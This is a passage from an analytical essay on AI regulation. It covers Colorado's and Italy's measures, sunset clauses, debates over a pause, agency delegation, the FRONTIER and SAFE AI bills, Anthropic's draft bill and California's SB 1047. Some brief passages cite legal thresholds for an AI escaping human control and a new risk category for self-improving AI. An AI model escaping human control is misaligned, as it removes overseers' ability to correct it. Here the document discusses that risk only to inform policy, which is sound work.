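The new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct errors and ask for human review. The new law is broader in one respect, because it removes exemptions for some businesses that federal agencies already regulate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

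Colorado's original law never applied to anyone, so nobody can measure its effect on discrimination. Its main harm was leaving companies unsure for two years what they would have to do. Supporters of palatability first can cite it as a law that legislators passed quickly and then fixed. But supporters of the duty of care would say that the companies won and that the fix removed the law's most valuable part. The long preparation time let legislators change the law before anyone had built a business around it, and the approaching start date gave both sides a reason to settle.

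### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority acted in haste, but it was enforcing an existing privacy law, the European Union's GDPR. It wanted OpenAI to explain how it used personal data and to keep young children out. OpenAI added a clearer privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked users their age. The block ended after four weeks.

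Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers' output fell by about half relative to the others', then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose in Italy. Later research on Italian programmers found no systematic effect on their overall output, so the early drop is weak evidence of lasting harm.

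Italy's block on ChatGPT also affected investors. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study that found wider gaps between the prices at which people offered to buy and sell Italian shares. These gaps usually widen when some traders know more than others. The effect was greatest for companies with few professional analysts and few foreign investors (foreign investors could still use AI). Small investors seem to have been using ChatGPT to understand companies that few analysts covered, and a privacy regulator could hardly have been expected to know this.

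### What five cases can prove

These five cases don't support the simple claim that quick laws backfire. Congress and New York's council took their time, and their laws have the weakest records. Australia's law, passed in eight days, had some of its intended effect. Colorado replaced its law before it could do much harm, and Italy's regulator withdrew its order after getting changes from OpenAI.

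These five cases are too few to show how often hasty or slow laws fail. People remember them because something went wrong, and a law that passes quickly and works is rarely cited as a warning. Slow laws can also have unintended effects. California passed its 2018 privacy act in about a week, while the European Union spent four years on the GDPR, which also had side effects. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that legislators should hurry.

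A better test would take a random sample of technology laws, record how many days and hearings each one took, and ask people who didn't know those figures to judge the results. It would also have to compare laws on similar problems, because legislators often hurry in an emergency, and a law written in an emergency may do badly because its problem is hard rather than because it was rushed.

Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) provide indirect evidence in *From Weber to Kafka*, a study of Italian legislation. When Italian politics became less stable in the early 1990s, parliament passed more poor-quality laws. They argue that politicians who may soon lose office want a reputation as reformers, and voters can't tell a good law from a bad one before they vote. This is evidence against laws that politicians pass to get credit before an election, but weaker evidence against a law that passes quickly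 because everyone already agrees on it.

People can also be harmed by the lack of a law. Before FOSTA, an American appeals court dismissed a suit by women who said that traffickers had advertised them on Backpage when they were children, because the website had immunity for its users' posts. Anyone counting FOSTA's harm to sex workers should also count the old immunity's harm to these women. Aguirre made this point about baselines, and it applies equally to harm that occurs during the years a design-first advocate spends on a draft.

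### Why flawed laws last, and what an expiry date does

The five cases are better evidence of how laws and orders get repaired than of how passing them quickly affects them. Italy's authority could lift its own order and did so in four weeks. Colorado needed the legislature and the governor to act, and took two years. Congress has more veto players than either, and Brookings notes that lawmakers showed little interest in revisiting FOSTA when GAO's findings came out.

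Whether a flawed law gets repaired also depends on whom it harms. Colorado's first law worried employers and technology companies, which can afford lobbyists. The bystanders harmed by FOSTA were largely sex workers, whom few politicians want to be seen helping, and a job applicant in New York may never learn that software rejected them. An AI law that burdens developers too much will therefore probably attract attempts to repair it, while one that requires too little of them will not, because the people at risk are scattered and mostly unaware of the risk. This is a bigger problem for advocates who expect to fix a weak law later than for those who expect to loosen a strict one.

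Some flawed rules also gain defenders, as the flat-fee fuel tank funds did. A company that has already paid to comply with a badly designed rule may want to keep it.

Legislators can prepare for mistakes by adding a review clause, which requires a study of the law by a set date, or a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. FOSTA had a narrow review clause that required GAO to report on restitution and damages. GAO did so, and the law stayed as it was. Australia's review will have much better evidence, because eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets out a study that follows children for more than two years. However, the government's review is due by December 10, 2027, and the last planned survey runs through November and December that year, so the reviewers may have to start without its results.

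A sunset clause is more powerful because it changes what happens when politicians can't agree. On the strictness scale used earlier, suppose the law stands at 1.9, the House majority wants a 3, the sixtieth senator wants a 4, and a newly elected president wants a 0. Without a sunset clause, the law survives because Congress won't repeal a law it prefers to nothing. With one, the law expires if the president vetoes its renewal.

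An expiry date helps get rid of a mistaken law, but it is dangerous when the law is good. Congress passed the federal assault weapons ban in 1994 for ten years, and it lapsed in 2004 although its supporters still wanted it. If an AI law had an expiry date, an AI industry that had grown richer in the meantime could end the law just by blocking the vote to renew it.

Expiry dates don't guarantee that lawmakers will seriously review a hasty law. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics an opportunity to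 change the law, but they could use it only after the public knew about the programme.

### Rules that might make AI more dangerous

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the forum writer 1a3orn tells four short stories about AI rules that defeat their own aim. 1a3orn does not predict that all four will happen, but strongly expects more than one of the underlying patterns if heavy regulation passes.

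- A safety researcher fears that her company's new model has a dangerous ability. After two months her manager orders her to stop looking and work only on a minor fault in face recognition, because an outdated rule requires the company to fix it.
- A regulator refuses a small group the computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work. It approves large requests from defence contractors, whose paperwork fits its forms.
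- After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to other countries, and within four years equally capable AI exists in places that care less about safety.
- A licensing law makes powerful open models illegal, so everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, which come to dominate the economy and then the government.

The five cases give the most support to the story about researchers leaving. Many prostitution websites moved their servers abroad after April 2018, and Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT block within days. But a classified-ads website can move to another country much more easily than a frontier developer, which needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Cheaper training would reduce this difference.

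The face-recognition story is also plausible. 1a3orn compares it to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, whose procedures can take up time without protecting anyone. New York's employers had to decide whether their software met a legal definition, which had little to do with whether it was fair. None of the five laws licensed a technology or rationed computing power, so they can't be used to test the other two stories.

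These stories mostly support the optimality-first premise that details decide whether a rule helps. A licensing law could exempt small experiments, for instance, and an agency could retire an outdated test. 1a3orn anticipates such fixes and asks readers to check whether each would run into similar trouble. The exemption for small experiments would need its own form, and somebody would have to decide who qualified.

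### Could a pause become permanent?

Hanson, who meant his liability formula as a substitute for stricter controls, argued against pause rules in September 2026. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, he objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that researchers will soon learn to control powerful AI and regulators will then relax. He sees little sign of such progress, so rules that last as long as regulators remain worried could last a very long time.

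Hanson also expects the rules to spread. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of three to thirty. Suppose reaching some dangerous level of ability takes $1 billion today. After three years, it would take $1 million if the cost fell tenfold a year, or between $37,000 and $37 million across his range. Regulators who wanted to keep AI below that level would have to watch a few companies at first and eventually many ordinary businesses in many countries. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson fears that an agency would end up supervising most computing, with something close to a world government enforcing its decisions.

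The calculation is less certain than it looks. Hanson's figure is for the cost of getting answers from AI, and the cost of training a new frontier model may fall more slowly. Regulators could also restrict only the most capable models of the day and leave models at older levels of ability unrestricted. Hanson replies that if such a rule held back the best models, more and more organisations would catch up and come under it.

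*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses nuclear power as a precedent. Building a reactor is legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors in 2011 and never restarted them. These examples show that a temporary stop can become permanent. However, countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute, so it would have a stronger reason to start again.

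In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a stop to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She compares refusing to stop for that reason to being on fire and not wanting it put out in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and that badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she counts as the same small kind of harm. The main objection to this last claim comes from the stories about researchers moving abroad and safety staff having to fix trivial faults, because rules with those effects would add to the danger without necessarily slowing AI.

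Commenters on Hanson's post raised other objections. One argued that a pause could help even without a brilliant discovery, because AI companies are rushing and making careless mistakes that they could avoid by applying what researchers already know. This commenter attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. Another asked why centuries of stifling bureaucracy would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. A third made the usual objection that liability, which Hanson prefers, can't deal with extinction.

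A simple inequality shows where they disagree. Let r be the chance that a pause prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise destroy the whole value of the future, q the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and f the share of the future's value that a permanent pause would lose. Ignoring the cost of a temporary delay, the pause is worthwhile if

r > q × f

If q is 20 percent and f is one half, the pause has to prevent the catastrophe at least one time in ten. Grace thinks q is very small, while Hanson thinks it is substantial. He told a commenter that he sees a low chance of AI killing everyone soon and great value in a successful AI civilisation, even one without humans. Past technology laws offer some evidence about q but almost none about r.

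Advocates of a pause could lower q by giving the pause an expiry date and requiring a vote to extend it. This would help less if legislators renewed the pause as routinely as they renewed most of the Patriot Act. The pause would also lapse if they failed to agree on an extension, even if the danger remained.

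## How much to leave to an agency

An agency can often fix a rule faster than a legislature can, as Italy's privacy authority did when it lifted its block on ChatGPT after four weeks. But it can change only what the statute leaves open. This is a reason for people who put palatability first to favor a vague law with a capable agency behind it, because legislators can pass it without settling their disagreements and leave the details to the agency. People who put optimality first have reason to worry about such a law, since the quality of the rule will depend on the agency's choices.

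Vague wording can win votes for a bill. On the strictness scale used earlier, the president would veto any bill that specifies a number above 2, but the sixtieth senator wants a 4. Suppose the bill instead tells an agency to require "appropriate" safeguards. The president expects the official he appoints to choose 1.5, and the senator expects the next president's official to choose 4, so both can support the same wording. Both could be right, because the rule could be loose for two years and strict after that. But a president who anticipated the later, stricter rule might veto the bill.

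### When legislators delegate

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. A committee can write the details itself, but that takes time and expertise, and its members may bend the law to suit their own districts. Handing the work to an agency saves the effort but gives the choice to officials who may want something else. Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much discretion some 250 important American laws gave away. In simplified form, their measure is

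discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of possible constraints used)

One measure of agency discretion counts 14 kinds of constraint, such as deadlines, public hearings and reports to Congress. If 40 of a law's 100 main provisions give power to an agency and Congress uses seven of the 14 constraints, the law scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Congress gave agencies more discretion on technical subjects and less when the president was from the other party.

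John Huber and Charles Shipan add in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) that legislators who distrust an agency also need the staff and time to write a detailed statute. In American state laws on health care for the poor, divided government produced longer statutes mainly where the legislature was well resourced.

For AI, the two main influences on delegation conflict. The subject is about as technical as any that Congress handles, which favours delegation. But Democrats are due to retake Congress in January 2027 while Trump will still appoint the agency's officials, which favours a long statute with many constraints on the agency. The theory predicts only what legislators will do, and a legislature that distrusts an agency and lacks expertise may well write a detailed law that is wrong.

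### What the Supreme Court changed

For 40 years after the *Chevron* decision of 1984, American courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries statute that let the government put observers on fishing boats but did not specify whether the owners of herring boats had to pay for them. The agency had decided that they did. Judges must now find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, and may treat the agency's view as no more than a helpful opinion.

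Congress can still explicitly leave a decision to an agency. It can tell the agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and a court will then mostly check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave reasons. So the phrase "appropriate safeguards" in the example would still delegate the decision, but an agency could no longer count on filling gaps where the statute is silent.

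The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's electricity generation away from coal, and the court found the phrase too vague to authorise this. An agency that used a general power over "safety" to halt the training of frontier models would probably meet the same objection.

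Both decisions weaken the plan of passing a vague law and letting an agency improve it. Legislators now have to write the most important powers into the bill itself, where opponents can see them and vote against them.

### An air conditioner test

Even an agency with clear authority may use it badly. The Energy Department had every power it needed when it set its test for portable air conditioners, but one weighting factor in the test caused the damage. Wentworth uses the same test to show why drafting matters.

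A single-hose machine takes air from the room, uses it to carry heat away, and blows it outside. Outdoor air then leaks in to replace it. A two-hose machine draws that air from outside instead, so it largely avoids the leak.

Suppose a single-hose machine removes 10,000 units of heat an hour, but the leak brings back 200 units for every degree Fahrenheit that the outdoor air is warmer than the room. The final test used outdoor air 15°F warmer than the room in one condition and 3°F warmer in the other.

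| Outdoor air | Heat that leaks back | Net cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 15°F warmer | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 3°F warmer | 600 | 9,400 |
| Rating, with 80% weight on the mild condition | 1,080 | 8,920 |

On a hot day the machine loses 30 percent of its cooling to the leak, but the rating shows a loss of about 11 percent. A shopper comparing labels would see little reason to pay for a second hose.

The department did this openly, explaining in its final rule that the milder conditions and new weights would "mitigate De' Longhi's concerns". De' Longhi was one of the manufacturers that had complained. Wentworth found the weak point by reading that explanation and looking up what had changed. He concludes that anyone who looks can find such changes without much difficulty, and suggests publishing plain accounts of them to embarrass regulators, although he expects regulators would then learn to be more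 subtle.

The department also had a respectable argument for the change, because people run air conditioners for many more mild hours than very hot ones. An outsider therefore can't be certain that it was a favour to the manufacturers. That uncertainty makes this kind of dilution easier, as does not having to repeal the rule or defend a loophole.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. Businesses may have sent more useful comments, but the result is worrying for safety rules either way, because the people at risk hardly ever comment.

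### Three bills and a leaked draft

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Anthropic's leaked draft would also put Commerce in charge, but with much less power.

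| Proposal | Who tests models | What the agency may decide | How the government can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Minimum contents of developers' safety plans, and who may be a verifier | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Whether to approve each advanced model | The regulator withholds approval |
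| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No standards for models or evaluators | Commerce asks a federal court |

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most for an agency to decide. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, lists the tasks a new office would have: licensing the verifiers, writing the rules for their reports, deciding which changes to a model are big enough to count, reviewing the Act's thresholds and handling confidential incident reports. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a 180-day deadline for most of the main rules. An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would be in charge.

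The July text sets a standard that resembles the economists' idea of an optimal rule. A developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. But the text gives none of these numbers. For example, a model with $150 million of benefits and a 0.5 percent chance of an accident would pass if the accident would cost $20 billion (an expected harm of $100 million) but fail if it would cost $40 billion ($200 million). Congress would leave such estimates to verifiers, who would use methods approved by the under secretary.

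The same text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets the under secretary raise that number but not lower it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous but no longer covered, and only Congress could extend coverage to it. Green-Lowe's answer to the charge that thresholds go out of date was to have an office update them, which works only if the office can also lower them.

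Lori Trahan, the Democrat who leads the bill, released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, and made the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged the bill's predecessor the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. If states can add their own rules, a federal agency that uses its discretion timidly does less damage.

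The SAFE AI Act would give an agency the most power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this is enough power to ban fully automated AI research. Because the power is explicit, it would be more likely to survive a major questions challenge than a general duty to keep AI safe. The definitional problem that troubled Lorica would remain, but CAISI, rather than Congress, would have to decide what counts as meaningful oversight and how to measure capability growth.

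Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. The delay would also affect which administration uses the discretion the bill grants. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of its powers would start in September 2028, four months before the next president takes office. Democrats who distrust Trump's officials might not mind that effect.

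Narrower bills also delegate decisions to agencies. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers and other experts. Developers know the most about what is technically sensible, but they also have a reason to favor thresholds that require fewer reports.

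In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The SAFE AI Act would meet this demand, but even the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

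### Who may block a model, and who can overrule them

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must put the factual basis in writing, apply any testing methods the department has published, and consult the under secretary, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

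The order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer could then ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, DC, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Congress would receive a copy of every order. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the limits are about 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew.

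Much depends on how courts would read the word "imminent". The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself can be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close. Before 2024 a court would probably have accepted the Secretary's reading if it was reasonable, but now the judges would decide for themselves, possibly in the middle of an emergency. Adding a sentence to the bill to specify which reading applies would avoid this.

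Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, cites Politico's report that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had escaped human control. To act, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. This goes further than *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies on what the law means but left courts giving considerable weight to their findings of fact. A judge with no technical training would have to decide afresh whether a model could escape its developer's control.

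The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm from not blocking it.

The proposals also differ on whether a model can be used while its safety is in dispute. Suppose a dispute lasts six weeks and the model earns $50 million a week. Blocking a safe model for that long would cost $300 million, counting all the lost revenue as a loss to society. If an accident would cost $20 billion, the expected harm from leaving the model in use exceeds $300 million once the chance of an accident in those six weeks is above 1.5 percent. The FRONTIER Act would normally keep the model off during the dispute, while Anthropic's draft would let it stay on until a court ruled. The MONITOR Act would keep a new model off until the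 regulator approved it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the other proposals.

A company can have an honest reason for preferring judges. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being the target of "a capricious executive branch", and a Secretary who can switch off a model on a written finding could use that power against a political enemy. This fits delegation theory, in which people who distrust an agency try to limit its choices. But that worry does not explain why the evaluators would need no licence or why Commerce could never set a standard. Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals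 would deal with some of the other complaints.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties, "targeted emergency authority" and due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text. A separate group of senators was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Those two decisions are the most likely to determine whether the law would have any effect.

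### Old words, new subject

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies without a new statute. Since 1938 it has enforced a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which Congress wrote without computers in mind. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had confirmed in October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

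An agency with broad, long-standing powers can put pressure on developers within months, while Congress is still debating drafts. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work and they don't, that is ordinary deception, which consumer law covers. Consumer law is an awkward fit for harm to bystanders who never bought anything. The Federal Trade Commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. If it tried to license frontier models to prevent "unfair" practices, courts would probably block it under the major questions doctrine.

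Congress can also take the power away. In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at young children on the ground that it was unfair. Advertisers and food companies objected, and in 1980 Congress barred the commission from using unfairness as the basis for such a rule. An agency that interprets an old phrase very broadly needs political support almost as much as a legislator with a new bill does.

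### Would a pause be harder to capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a rule or regulator is bent to serve the firms it regulates. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments are fit to manage AI risk at all. In the comments, he argued that firms are better than governments at taking account of distant costs. His example was a farmer about to retire, who won't ruin the soil because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. He accepted that firms' incentives are badly wrong in other ways, and asked whether anyone can rely on government to improve them. One commenter replied that his argument goes too far, since voters can and do choose representatives who care about what happens after they leave office. The farmer is also a weak comparison for AI firms, because the farmer owns the soil, while most of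 the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on strangers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that supporters of regulation already agreed with Tabarrok that it often misfires, but thought the world was in more danger without it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that he had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture might make AI *more* dangerous. He also distrusted the argument that a risky measure is worth trying because things are desperate. If you think everything is doomed, he argued, your best hope is that you are wrong, and in that case you should avoid breaking things. He thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of putting governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would do it better.

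Kokotajlo answered that by this logic nobody should operate on a patient who is likely to die otherwise. He said he had raised capture with Ngo many times, had considered it the most likely outcome, and had seriously doubted whether their work was helping. He wanted specific rules, not more regulation in general. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and why they think those systems are safe.

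He would have been happy with a pause, but expected the companies to be too powerful to allow one. He thought some other proposals were better and more feasible, though also more complicated and easier to corrupt. He liked that a pause would be harder "to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced."

Simple arithmetic supports his view. Suppose companies have a 10 percent chance of swaying each decision that a law leaves open, independently of the others. A rule with two such decisions has an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of having no decision swayed, while a rule with twelve has only a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²). The FRONTIER Act's new office would have at least twelve decisions to make.

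But the few decisions a pause requires are very large. Somebody has to decide which training runs it covers and when it ends, and companies would concentrate their lobbying on those decisions. A commenter warned that the political mood favoured a selective pause that would let the powerful carry on. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a danger, and thought rules built on tests and safety measures were especially likely to end up exempting the big companies that most need to stop. His disillusionment about this was partly why he left OpenAI. An exemption for "laboratories with approved safety plans", for example, could protect the exempted companies from competitors.

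The advantage of a plain rule is probably that people can see when somebody bends it. A newspaper can explain in one sentence that a pause exempts the three largest companies, whereas it took a table to explain why an 80 percent weight on mild weather makes a single-hose air conditioner look better than it is. That visibility helps only against capture by industry. Ngo was at least as worried about what governments would do with control over AI, and a pause that governments enforce does little to address that worry.

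### Safeguards against capture

The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, tried to address this problem in its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would make the agency publish the exemptions it grants, so that any favours are visible. It would also let citizens petition the agency, which would then have to answer people other than companies.

Petitions have a mixed record. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007, and the first rules came in 2010. The petitioners succeeded, but eleven years is too long for AI. At the Food and Drug Administration, companies have used citizen petitions for their own purposes. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016) studied a kind of petition that can delay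 cheaper rivals to brand-name drugs. They found that brand-name companies filed most of these petitions and that the agency rejected about nine in ten. A right to petition needs a short deadline for the agency's answer, and perhaps a way to dismiss a competitor's petition quickly.

Putting government evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, should give them better information than any outside audit. It would also bring them closer to the people they judge. American bank examiners work this way, and David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision in 2009 after the financial crisis, found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, and so might barring them from jobs at companies they have examined. Evaluators who work outside the companies are not necessarily independent either.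 Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, and notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has several safeguards. Verifiers would have to disclose who funds them. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers are, though its report on FOSTA shows that Congress can receive such a report and do nothing. State attorneys general could ask for the verifiers' reports, challenge what a developer blacks out, and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. The last safeguard is probably the strongest, because a company would have to win over many officials from both parties instead of one under secretary. But the attorneys general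 would enforce rules that the under secretary wrote. If companies had already weakened those rules, as air conditioner makers may have weakened their test, states would have little left to enforce.

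## California: what was proposed, what passed and what followed

California has tried a detailed AI safety bill, a milder bill that followed an expert report, and several popular measures that passed quickly. The state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). So it can regulate much of the industry without waiting for Congress, unless a federal law overrides state law.

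### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the California Legislature's summary, from January 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and show the attorney general the full audit report on request. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

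The liability provisions were fairly mild. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, a standard close to ordinary negligence, and the attorney general would have enforced it. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and did not require developers to carry insurance.

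Wiener had already made substantial concessions in August 2024. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, dropped the threat of prosecution for perjury, and agreed that the attorney general could not seek penalties before a model had caused harm or become an imminent threat. A planned Frontier Model Division, which would have enforced the rules, became a board inside an existing agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes.

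Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z remained opposed. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

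Polls on the bill gave nearly opposite results. In an AI Policy Institute poll of Californians that August, 70 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out bureaucrats' orders, and found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. This description was misleading, since hardly any small start-up could spend $100 million on training a model. But if the bill had gone to a public vote, its opponents would have used much the same words in their advertisements.

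The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto since about 1980.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought it might give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

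Newsom's objection can't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Industry pressure probably mattered too. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign against a bill that would in practice have set a national standard.

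### An expert report that left liability out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions in June 2025. It recommended more disclosure by developers, outside testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

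Weil and Arnold had told the group that insurance depends on liability, but an article in Tech Policy Press criticized the final report for lacking a substantive discussion of AI liability. It also criticized the timing, because more than half of the legislative year had passed, and compared Newsom's decision to commission a report with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. That comparison seems unfair, because the report led to a law within four months. The criticism about liability is harder to dismiss. Advocates of a particular design can't assume that a government's experts will compare it with the alternatives, even when the governor has asked for evidence.

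### SB 53 and its last-minute cuts

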